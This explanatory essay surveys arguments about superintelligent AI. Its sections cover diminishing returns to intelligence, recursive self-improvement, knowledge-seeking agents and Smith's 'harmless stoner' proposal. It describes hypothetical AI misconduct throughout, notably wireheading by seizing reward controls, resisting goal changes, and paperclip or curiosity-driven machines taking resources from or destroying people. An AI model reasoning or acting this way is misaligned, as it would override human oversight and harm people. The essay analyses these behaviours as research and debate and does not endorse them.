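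This proposal is about what people should build, and a superintelligence might not adopt the norms by itself. A paperclip maximiser would have an instrumental reason to follow them only if it thought the host might exist, could guess what the host wanted, and expected obedience to produce more paperclips. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a LessWrong post, objects that the idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens would want and whether they would think alike. It also questions whether anyone could test the idea.

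Bostrom's 2012 paper mentions two other reasons why a machine might take account of agents it had never met. It might think it was in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and behave accordingly. Or it might follow *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the act an agent would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If the machine believed that similar agents existed elsewhere, its own decision to help them would be evidence that they had decided to help it. Bostrom notes that it could act this way without changing its final goals.

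The main objection to the case for cooperation is that agents would cooperate only while others have something to offer or threaten. Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and which cooperates with people because that is the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would yield more, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". The last row of the table is a similar case, because the stronger machine loses nothing by taking all the steel.

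The reply is strong against cooperation that is only a means to an end. It is weaker if an agent has made keeping its agreements a final goal, because the agent would then have a reason to keep them even after its partners became powerless. People would benefit only if they had been among those partners, had bargained for adequate terms, and could check that the agent had changed its goals.

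## Does each gain in intelligence buy less power over the world?

Writers on AI risk often assume that a large enough lead in intelligence would give a superintelligence overwhelming power over humanity. A superintelligence that wanted only to make paperclips, and was certain to win a fight, would then have no reason to share its steel with people. Several sceptics doubt this assumption. They accept that machines may become more intelligent than people, but expect each further gain in intelligence to add less to what the machines can do.

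### Why there might be a ceiling

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of machine intelligence, made a version of this argument in a series of posts in March 2026. He described intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into new skills. Such a ratio has a maximum, just as an engine can't get more energy from its fuel than the fuel contains. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes him as saying that increasing intelligence is like "making the ball rounder", since polishing a nearly perfect sphere hardly changes it. (Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity, but thinks the post is mostly wrong.) Chollet believes that smart people are close to this limit but not at it. He expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these from tools.

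Even a perfect reasoner would make mistakes about events that are partly random. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this "irreducible error" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The best anyone can do is to guess heads every time and be right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses heads on a random 60 per cent of tosses will be right less often:

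0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

This person could gain eight percentage points by thinking harder, and after that more intelligence would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor think human performance is already near the limit in many areas, and that there are relatively few real-world tasks where AI could far outperform people, as it has in chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that power, the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can change the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, AI is another tool and could not, in any useful sense, be more intelligent than people who use it. The comparison is less reassuring if those people stop contributing. As Narayanan and Kapoor observe, a human paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves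 it recommends.

A lack of facts may be a bigger obstacle than randomness. The investor Clifford Sosin, in *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That*, argues that reasoning can fill gaps between known facts but cannot create new ones. Sébastien, in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, summarises the implication that reasoning alone can solve problems in law, coding and mathematics, but somebody has to run the experiment in biology, materials science and economics. A brilliant chemist can make a good guess today about whether a drug harms the liver after two years of use, but has to wait two years to find out.

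Intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments. Suppose that one of 1,000 chemicals is poisonous, and a test can show whether a mixture contains it. Testing the chemicals one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half the remaining suspects each time takes ten. But no method that relies on yes-or-no results can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests, so a superintelligence with no other information would need ten as well.

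These arguments make a limit plausible, but they are less help in locating it. The psychologist Steven Pinker has also argued that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that progress will no doubt level off eventually, but that nobody has a compelling argument for expecting this at any particular point, such as just below human level. He is right that a general argument for a limit can't show where it is. Narayanan and Kapoor go further by naming particular tasks on which they think people are already close to the limit, so their claim can be checked.

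### Predicting and steering

Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow into large ones, show how quickly the returns to better information can fall. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches 100 per cent. If e is the error at the start, the forecast lasts for

T = 2 days × log<sub>2</sub>(100% / e)

- Starting error of 1%: T = 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(100) ≈ 13 days
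- Starting error of 0.001%: T = 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(100,000) ≈ 33 days

Making the data a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Forecasting a year ahead would require an initial error of about one part in 10<sup>55</sup>. These numbers are only illustrative, but real weather has a similar limit. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts it at about 15 days. A superintelligence could build a better model of the atmosphere and choose better places for its instruments, but even with a perfect model, measurement error would limit how far ahead it could forecast.

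Steering a system can be much easier than predicting it. Many people can balance an upright broom on their palm by watching it and moving their hand, though nobody can predict which way it would fall if left alone. Suppose an agent measures a chaotic system every day to within 1 per cent and can push it back towards the state it wants. The error grows only to about 1.4 per cent before the next measurement, so the agent never has to forecast more than a day ahead. This works only if the agent can push hard enough and often enough. Nobody can do that with the weather, but an agent that cannot predict storms may still be able to build a roof that survives all of them.

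### How much is a small improvement worth?

Whether returns diminish depends partly on what one counts. Suppose a system gets better at making decisions, and each improvement removes nine-tenths of its remaining mistakes:

| Accuracy per decision | Expected mistakes in 1,000 separate decisions | Chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake | Chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake |
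|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 10 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 99% | 90% |

If the decisions are separate, as in approving insurance claims, each improvement prevents a tenth as many mistakes as the one before. If the system has to get 1,000 steps right in a row, the first improvement barely helps, and the next two make the task feasible. Returns diminish here too, but only once accuracy is extremely high. This assumes that one mistake ruins the whole task. A system that could notice and repair its mistakes would do better at every level of accuracy.

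Small advantages can also decide contests that have many rounds. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round has about an 84 per cent chance of winning a best-of-101 match and a 99.9 per cent chance in a best-of-1,001 match. A machine that trades against people all day might therefore need to be only slightly better than they are to come out ahead. A war or an election happens only once, so the better side can more easily lose through bad luck.

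Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed nearly the opposite of what Chollet claims. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes his view that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to build and run it, while the value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". The first claim implies diminishing returns in intelligence, but the second could offset them. Suppose each doubling of resources adds one unit of intelligence, and each unit doubles the value of what the system does. Doubling the resources would then double the value, and if value grew super-exponentially, it would eventually more than double. If both claims are true, it would be worth spending more and more on intelligence, but if Chollet is right, this would stop being true near his limit.

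*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that to speak of steady gains in intelligence, we need a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts, and that nobody has justified one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject linear models of intelligence and expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. Alexander replies that AI models' abilities tend to rise together, citing research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on a typical benchmark. He adds that a machine that keeps improving at everything should eventually beat people even in its weaker areas. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that one AI can be more intelligent than another, but it doesn't show how much extra power a higher score brings.

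### Speed, copies and memory

A machine might become powerful without reasoning much better than a person, for example by working faster. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of the forecaster's research in half an hour. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board to answer one question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels to answer another. A person could do either, but few would bother for a single question.

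Narayanan and Kapoor think speed is irrelevant in most areas. Where it matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build an automated tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole. This works well when the fast part is narrow, but is less convincing for research or business strategy, where a machine that does a month's work overnight leaves its supervisors little chance to follow what it did.

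The ability to copy an AI may matter even more. Training a surgeon takes many years and produces one surgeon, whereas a trained AI can run on as many computers as its owner can afford. Extra copies don't always add up to a better mind. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves by vote. But a thousand copies can do a thousand jobs, and an army or a company needs many competent workers more than it needs one genius.

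Memory is the hardest of these advantages for people to reproduce with tools. A scientist can think about only a few pages at a time, even though, as Chollet points out, a library holds more than any scientist can remember. A group of scientists also has to put its ideas into words before it can combine them. Linguists never wrote down rules complete enough for a computer to hold an ordinary conversation, but language models learned to do it from examples, and nobody can fully state what they learned. Economies or living cells might contain similar regularities that a machine could use but no person could hold in mind. Nobody knows how many exist, and some systems that look promising may turn out to be chaotic.

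### Returns on reinvested intelligence

An AI could also use its intelligence to design a more intelligent AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would start an "intelligence explosion", because designing machines is one of those activities. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks the argument depends on a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that for systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

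Yudkowsky borrows a number, k, from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a reactor. For AI, k would be the size of the further gain that each gain makes possible. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of intelligence:

- If k = 0.5, later redesigns add 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20.
- If k = 1, every redesign adds another 10, as in Chalmers's thesis.
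- If k = 1.1, the gains keep growing, and the fiftieth is more than 100 times the first.

The first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much can depend on small differences. Its neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed. With the same k but no delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers this as an illustration and says he is not arguing by analogy.

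He describes a different argument for each range of k. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because steady improvement takes exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only log(w). With w = 1,000 and logarithms to base ten, it gets back 3. Reinvesting that raises the total only to log(1,003), or about 3.001, and further rounds add practically nothing. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has arguably been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth that is already happening. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, and an AI improves itself quickly by rewriting its software or getting more hardware.

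The case for an intelligence explosion rests partly on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder for natural selection to produce. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". People have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to make their neurons faster, whereas an AI could buy faster processors with money it earned. This is a reason to expect an AI's growth to differ from human growth, but it does not determine the value of k.

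Another problem with Chalmers's thesis is that it depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. The same series of machines could show equal gains on one scale and shrinking gains on another, which would give different values of k. It is safer to ask how quickly machines improve at something countable, such as finishing research projects.

Recent evidence is mixed. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay from November 2026, summarises the dispute. On the sceptical side, Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research, and that faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined progress at Anthropic and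 guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the recent acceleration. The writer Dwarkesh Patel expects that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one.

METR's estimate relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's own measure of capability, so outsiders can't easily check it. Even if the estimate is correct, it does not show that k is above 1. AI could speed up research for a while, with more people and chips also contributing, and the gains could still shrink later. According to the essay, the outcome depends on whether the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

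### Have the sceptics' predictions held up?

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that test their view. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expected the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. The usual method is to give a general-purpose language model a program that guides it through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* tried one such system, made by the company FutureSearch, by asking whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three assistants and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7 per cent.

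In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still rated human forecasters above AI, but projected that AI could overtake its general community by April 2026 and its selected professionals by mid-2027. In July, as *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

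The cup had hundreds of entrants, who answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether an American state would restrict data centres. The entrants whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest earned the most points. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning bot. He told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had together raised more than $15 million.

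Liang's win is impressive, but it does not refute the prediction. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup ranked individual entries, so it did not test whether a bot could beat a good team with its own tools. The scoring may also have favoured a program that can update all its forecasts day and night, even if its judgement is no better. The questions covered only four months, and a forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks people still do better on questions that span years, although nobody has had time to test this properly.

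Skill at forecasting what will happen may not carry over to forecasting what would happen if somebody acted. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, the AIs of the time did significantly worse. Experts consulted for the essay said AI was probably still worse than the best people at conditional questions. An agent that wants power needs conditional forecasts to compare the results of different plans.

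Profits are another form of evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the luckiest traders are always the ones people hear about. FutureSearch's portfolio of $100,000 had grown by a more ordinary 6 per cent since June.

Parity with skilled people is also roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts. If human forecasters are near the limit set by chance, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving; otherwise, it should pull ahead by a growing margin. It was certainly possible to do better than ordinary forecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the best human performers, could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Nobody yet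 knows how much better than superforecasters it is possible to be. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For forecasting, "already" seems premature, but AI's rapid progress makes the prediction look much less safe than it did in 2025.

The persuasion prediction is harder to test because it is about people acting against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier study in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others risked no more than a £20 bonus, which they could give to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so an AI could be far better than any human fundraiser without refuting the prediction. For a real test, researchers would have to ask people to do something that clearly harmed them. No responsible researcher would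 let them go through with it, so the prediction may remain unrefuted partly because it is so hard to test.

### Less power, the same goal

If the sceptics are right, a superintelligence would have the same goals but be less able to achieve them. That would make disaster less likely, and might make it worthwhile for the machine to bargain with people.

Lower returns would also affect how long an agent thought before acting. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a project that will last 1,000 days, and it loses a day's production for each day it spends planning. The first day of planning raises later output by 10 per cent, the second by 1 per cent and the third by 0.1 per cent, which adds about 100 days, 10 days and 1 day of production respectively. The machine should plan for two days, since a third would gain only about as much production as it lost. It would then have nothing more worth learning,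 but it would still have about 998 days of work ahead.

An agent that might revise its goals after enough reflection is a partial exception. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to keep thinking about its goals if doing so brings no more paperclips. Steeply diminishing returns could therefore leave such an agent with its original goal, because it would stop reflecting before it found a reason to change that goal.

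## Would an AI stop acting once it had learned all it could?

Whether a superintelligence would stop acting once it had learned all it could depends on why it seeks knowledge. If its final goal is to know things, it would have no reason to act once it could learn nothing more. But if it seeks knowledge in order to make paperclips, it would still have paperclips to make, and would be best able to make them then. For example, the paperclip maximiser that planned for two days and then worked for 998 had nothing more worth learning after planning, but still had plenty to do.

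### Knowledge as a means

Decision theory gives a measure of what information is worth to an agent that wants something else. As Bostrom explains in a note, it is the expected value of the agent's best decisions with the information, minus the expected value of its best decisions without it. Take the planner that had to choose between a large factory with an even chance of being flooded and a mixed plan that would certainly make 6 million paperclips. Suppose a survey could tell it whether the flood will come:

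- Without the survey, it chooses the mixed plan: 6 million
- With the survey: 0.5 × 10 million + 0.5 × 6 million = 8 million

The survey is worth 2 million paperclips, so the planner should be willing to give up any smaller number to get it. Once the planner has the result, it starts building. A second survey of the same site would be worth nothing, because it could not change the decision.

In this model, information never has negative value. Bostrom warns that the model makes assumptions that often fail. For example, it assumes that other agents cannot see what the agent knows, but a bank clerk is in more danger if robbers can tell that she knows the combination to the safe.

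Learning and thinking also use resources. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock because it then has less need to process information. The adult still acts, pumping seawater through its body and filtering out food for the rest of its life. A superintelligence that had perfected its factories might likewise dismantle its research laboratories and keep the factories running.

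### Agents that want only to know

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau described a machine whose final goal is knowledge. It needs no teacher or reward, and aims only to explore its world completely. Like AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker in Armstrong's argument, it keeps a weighted list of hypotheses about what is producing its observations. But it values each observation by how improbable it thought it was. An observation with a probability of 1/8 scores −log<sub>2</sub>(1/8) = 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 scores 0.

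This works well in a world without chance, where an observation that the agent was unsure of always counts against some of its hypotheses. In a world with dice, the agent can go on collecting improbable observations without learning anything. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore changed the utility function to

U = H(beliefs before the observation) − H(beliefs after it)

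Here H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the agent is sure of one hypothesis and highest when all hypotheses seem equally likely. Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent doesn't mistake noise for information and avoids traps it could never escape. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that an ordinary agent with AIXI's starting beliefs generally learns only how well its own policy works.

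Under this formula, the agent's total gain can't exceed its initial uncertainty, because every gain is a fall in H and H cannot go below zero. If the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, its uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub>(1,024) = 10 bits. An experiment that eliminates half the remaining hypotheses yields one bit, so ten such experiments are enough. A badly chosen experiment that tests a single hypothesis yields only about 0.011 bits on average at first. Either way, the agent can learn at most 10 bits about which hypothesis is true.

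Some questions have no such ceiling. Suppose that the agent is tossing a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. For large n, it can expect the nth toss to teach it about 1/(2n) nats about the coin's bias. (A nat is another unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

| Number of tosses | Expected gain from the next toss | Expected total so far |
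|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 nats | 1.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 nats | 4.2 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 nats | 6.5 nats |

The gain from each toss shrinks towards zero, but the total grows without limit because the bias is a number with endless decimal places. Every hundredfold increase in tosses adds about 2.3 nats, or roughly one more decimal place. An agent with nothing else to do would toss the coin for ever. If each toss meant forgoing 0.001 nats that it could have learned elsewhere, it would move on after about 500 tosses.

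*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested approximate versions of these agents in small simulated mazes. An agent could sense only whether the tiles next to it were walls, and one tile dispensed a reward three-quarters of the time. In one set-up, the agent knew everything except where the dispenser was. Once the knowledge-seeker found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and began to wander at random. All its options now had a value of zero, so its utility function favoured neither moving nor standing still, and the program broke ties randomly. If the programmers had told it to break ties by standing still, it would have stopped for good.

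In another set-up, the knowledge-seeker also had to learn the layout. It found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze and was still learning from tiles it had already visited, because it treated each one rather like a coin of unknown bias. The reward-seekers in the same kind of maze more or less stopped exploring after about 150 steps, but they kept acting to get the reward. In a larger maze, one of them settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

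### Is there an end to what a machine can learn?

The agents in the proofs have unlimited computing power, so they never have to work out what follows from things they already believe. A real machine would have to. It could know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. The quickest known way to find out what many programs do is to run them, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt. A machine with the goal of learning every mathematical truth would always have questions left, although it might reach a point where it could answer none of them.

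The physical world also contains facts that are hard or impossible to get. According to Bostrom, the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually put its more distant regions permanently out of reach. Directly observing how gravity behaves at the smallest scales is possible in principle, but physicists would need energies about a quadrillion times higher than those in their largest collider. Chance also limits prediction, but Orseau and colleagues' agent stops investigating a die once it knows the odds.

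A knowledge-seeker might therefore stop acting without knowing everything, because the rest was out of reach. But it would first have to do everything that could teach it something, which could take a very long time. If knowledge were its only final goal, it could harm people, even though curiosity is a motive they recognise and often admire. It would want telescopes, colliders and computers, and would have no reason to leave people the land and metal it could use to build them. It might well find people interesting and still harm them, as biologists often harm the mice they study.

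Diminishing returns could make this worse. Each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many tosses as the last, so a machine whose only goal is the next decimal place has a reason to acquire a hundred times as many coins. A machine with several goals would switch to another one, but a machine whose only goal is knowledge has no other goal to pursue. People could not distract it with rewards either, judging by the similar machine in the maze.

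Exploration can also stop an agent from acting by destroying it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) considered reward-seekers that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying everything, though less and less often, because something it has neglected might be better. If each experiment carried a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 of them (0.99<sup>500</sup>). Assuming that the agent can't find a way to get nearly maximal rewards for ever, Cohen and colleagues proved that it will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself, which they count as being incapacitated.

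The theorem does not cover agents that seek only knowledge. These agents have a reason to be careful, since they cannot learn once they are destroyed. For agents that seek reward, Cohen and colleagues instead suggest letting a mentor choose the exploratory actions. The agent relies on the mentor less as it learns, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

### Dark rooms and noisy televisions

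An agent might also prefer to learn as little as possible. The neuroscientist Karl Friston holds that brains work to minimise surprise, where an observation is surprising if the brain's model of the world made it improbable. Critics asked why, in that case, animals do not find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle in an imaginary conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

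Friston's side answers that surprise depends on what the agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that evolution and learning have given agents expectations about their own condition, such as not being dehydrated, so most would be very surprised to find themselves shut in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not be. Suppose that a person's model gives a probability of 1/1,000 to sitting in the dark all day, and a bat's model gives it 9/10:

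- Person: −log<sub>2</sub>(1/1,000) ≈ 10 bits of surprise
- Bat: −log<sub>2</sub>(9/10) ≈ 0.15 bits of surprise

The person can reduce her surprise by leaving or by turning on the lights. In an interview quoted on the blog Slate Star Codex, Friston says people would turn on the lights first.

Sun and Firestone (2020) objected that people also ride rollercoasters and seek out surprises for the thrill. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that wants few prediction errors in the long run has to be curious now. Others proposed that agents make optimistic predictions. For example, a hungry man predicts that he will have a full stomach, and eats to make the prediction come true. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark treat goals in general as predictions that the brain holds with great confidence.

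This explains why the man leaves the dark room, but only by using his prediction of a full stomach where most people would use a desire for food. Klein, commenting on the debate, thought that theories of this kind arguably have no satisfying account of motivation. Whoever is right about brains, a machine that minimised surprise and had no expectations about being fed, busy or in company could well stay in the dark room.

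The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) points out that an animal that acted only to reduce surprise could fail to reproduce. A male funnel-web spider can live in his den for years, ambushing passing prey, and staying there one more day always reduces surprise. But no female will come to him, so males who always stayed at home would leave no offspring. AI systems have not been shaped by natural selection, but developers do something similar when they discard a system that does nothing.

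Curious agents have the opposite weakness, because anything random can hold their attention. In the maze experiments, Aslanides and colleagues describe agents of Orseau's original kind as "hooked on noise" when one tile produces random signals. In 2018, researchers found the same problem in neural networks trained to seek out whatever they failed to predict. They put a television showing random pictures in a simulated maze, and it drew the agents away from exploring, which became known as the noisy-television problem.

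The remedy is to reward learning instead of surprise. A fair coin delivers one bit of surprise at every toss, however often the agent has tossed it, while what the agent learns about its bias falls towards zero. Neural networks can't calculate that second quantity exactly, so researchers use substitutes. *An information-geometric approach to artificial curiosity*, a 2026 conference presentation, adds a bonus to the ordinary reward:

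r(s) + β r̄(s)

Here r(s) is the reward for being in state s, r̄(s) is the curiosity bonus, and β sets how much the bonus counts. Researchers can make the bonus larger for states the agent rarely visits. An agent that has watched television for hours then gets little bonus for watching more, provided it treats all the pictures as one state. If curiosity is only a bonus, the agent still has the ordinary reward to pursue when the bonus fades.

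### Intelligence without drives

All these agents have something to maximise. Someone who agrees with Hume might object that intelligence alone provides no motive, so a pure intellect would never act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a compatible distinction, treating agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the actions open to an agent. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A machine might likewise have intelligence but no goals, and the paper proposes such a machine, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without trying to bring anything about.

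An intelligence without drives therefore seems possible, but it might be easy to give it some. Aslanides and colleagues note that their knowledge-seekers differ from the corresponding reward-seeker only in their utility functions, and learn and plan in the same way. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) similarly fits knowledge-seeking and several other motivations into one mathematical framework. Armstrong's Oracle also needs no goals of its own, but anyone could connect it to an agent that has some. People who want work done would have good reason to give such systems drives.

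Post-training already strengthens whatever tendencies help an AI assistant complete tasks. A coding assistant can fix a bug without being curious about it or learning anything lasting from it. Developers usually freeze the network before releasing it, so fixing a thousand similar bugs leaves it unchanged, and the assistant will still fix the next one.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) argues that agents act because the fundamental goal of any living system is to maintain its own existence. That may be true of living things, but a trained assistant can work through a list of tasks without caring whether it survives. Its tendency to finish tasks is enough to make it act, whether or not that tendency amounts to a final goal.

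A language model stops because training has shaped when it produces the marker that ends its turn, not because it has run out of things to learn. Some instructions, such as keeping a website running, have no natural end, and even a finished task usually leaves something to check. Developers who want an AI to stop when a task is done have to train it to treat the task as finished, even when one more check would make it slightly more certain.

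## Would an AI settle for a state of satisfaction?

An AI might stop because it was content, even if it still had plenty to do. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this argument in his blog post *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025). Economists usually assume *local nonsatiation*, which means that whatever people have, some small change would make them better off. A *bliss point* is a state that nothing could improve on. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, Smith argues that an AI able to rewrite its utility function could give itself a bliss point. It would then have no use for unlimited water, energy or land, and no reason to take them from people.

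Smith thinks humanity is already moving in this direction. As societies have become richer, their consumption of goods has levelled off and they have shifted towards services. He suggests letting fairly smart AIs modify their own utility functions so that each could become a "harmless stoner".

The comparison with rich societies offers only modest support. A family with two cars may spend its next pay rise on piano lessons because a third car would add little. Its preferences may not have changed, so the example shows that some wants have limits, but not that anyone would choose to want less. In 2012 Bostrom argued that extra resources are useful for almost any goal. He therefore called it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence without rivals would be content with enough computers to run its mind and some virtual reality, even though it would not need the status and influence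 for which people largely gather wealth.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made a similar point in a tweet, which the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* calls tongue-in-cheek. His "Lebowski theorem", named after the contented layabout in the film *The Big Lebowski*, holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with "a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay in a series on arguments against AI catastrophe, explains the reasoning. A machine clever enough to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips could more easily bribe somebody to change its source code, or fire gamma rays into its own memory to maximise its utility counter.

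### Who would accept the offer?

Goal-content integrity would lead a paperclip maximiser to refuse a rewrite of its goal that made every outcome count as perfect, because it expects a million paperclips if it keeps its current goal and none if it changes it. It would also have no reason to use the gamma rays, which would raise the number in its memory without adding any paperclips to the world. Bach compares how hard the two tasks are, but difficulty matters only if both achieve what the agent wants. A mother whose child is missing would keep searching even if it were much easier to take a pill that made her believe the child was at home.

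An agent that wants its own reward signal would choose differently. Suppose that it earns an average reward of 0.6 a day by doing its job, and that it could seize the controls and set the reward to 1. Over 1,000 days, it compares:

- Do the job: 1,000 × 0.6 = 600
- Seize the controls: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000

An agent that wants reward can secure the reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure, which is called *wireheading*. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. The Lebowski theorem, which holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its reward function, is therefore plausible for agents that want reward but wrong for agents that want something in the outside world.

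Rewriting a goal and seizing a signal are different acts. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study the first. They imagine an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead, changing its utility function to one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values its own future. Suppose that it has 100 games left, and would win 60 of them if it kept trying but only 5 if it stopped caring:

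| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will play as before | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, taking its later carelessness into account | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might change its goal or even damage its own circuits. The realistic agent keeps playing chess. Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of all three results for agents that can make any change to themselves at any time and know what each change will do.

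Smith's argument needs something like the hedonistic agent. An AI that foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its present goal will decline to become a stoner, even if it would be blissful afterwards. Developers could perhaps build a hedonistic agent on purpose, but greater intelligence would not turn a realistic agent into one. If anything, better foresight would help an ignorant agent avoid changing its goal by accident.

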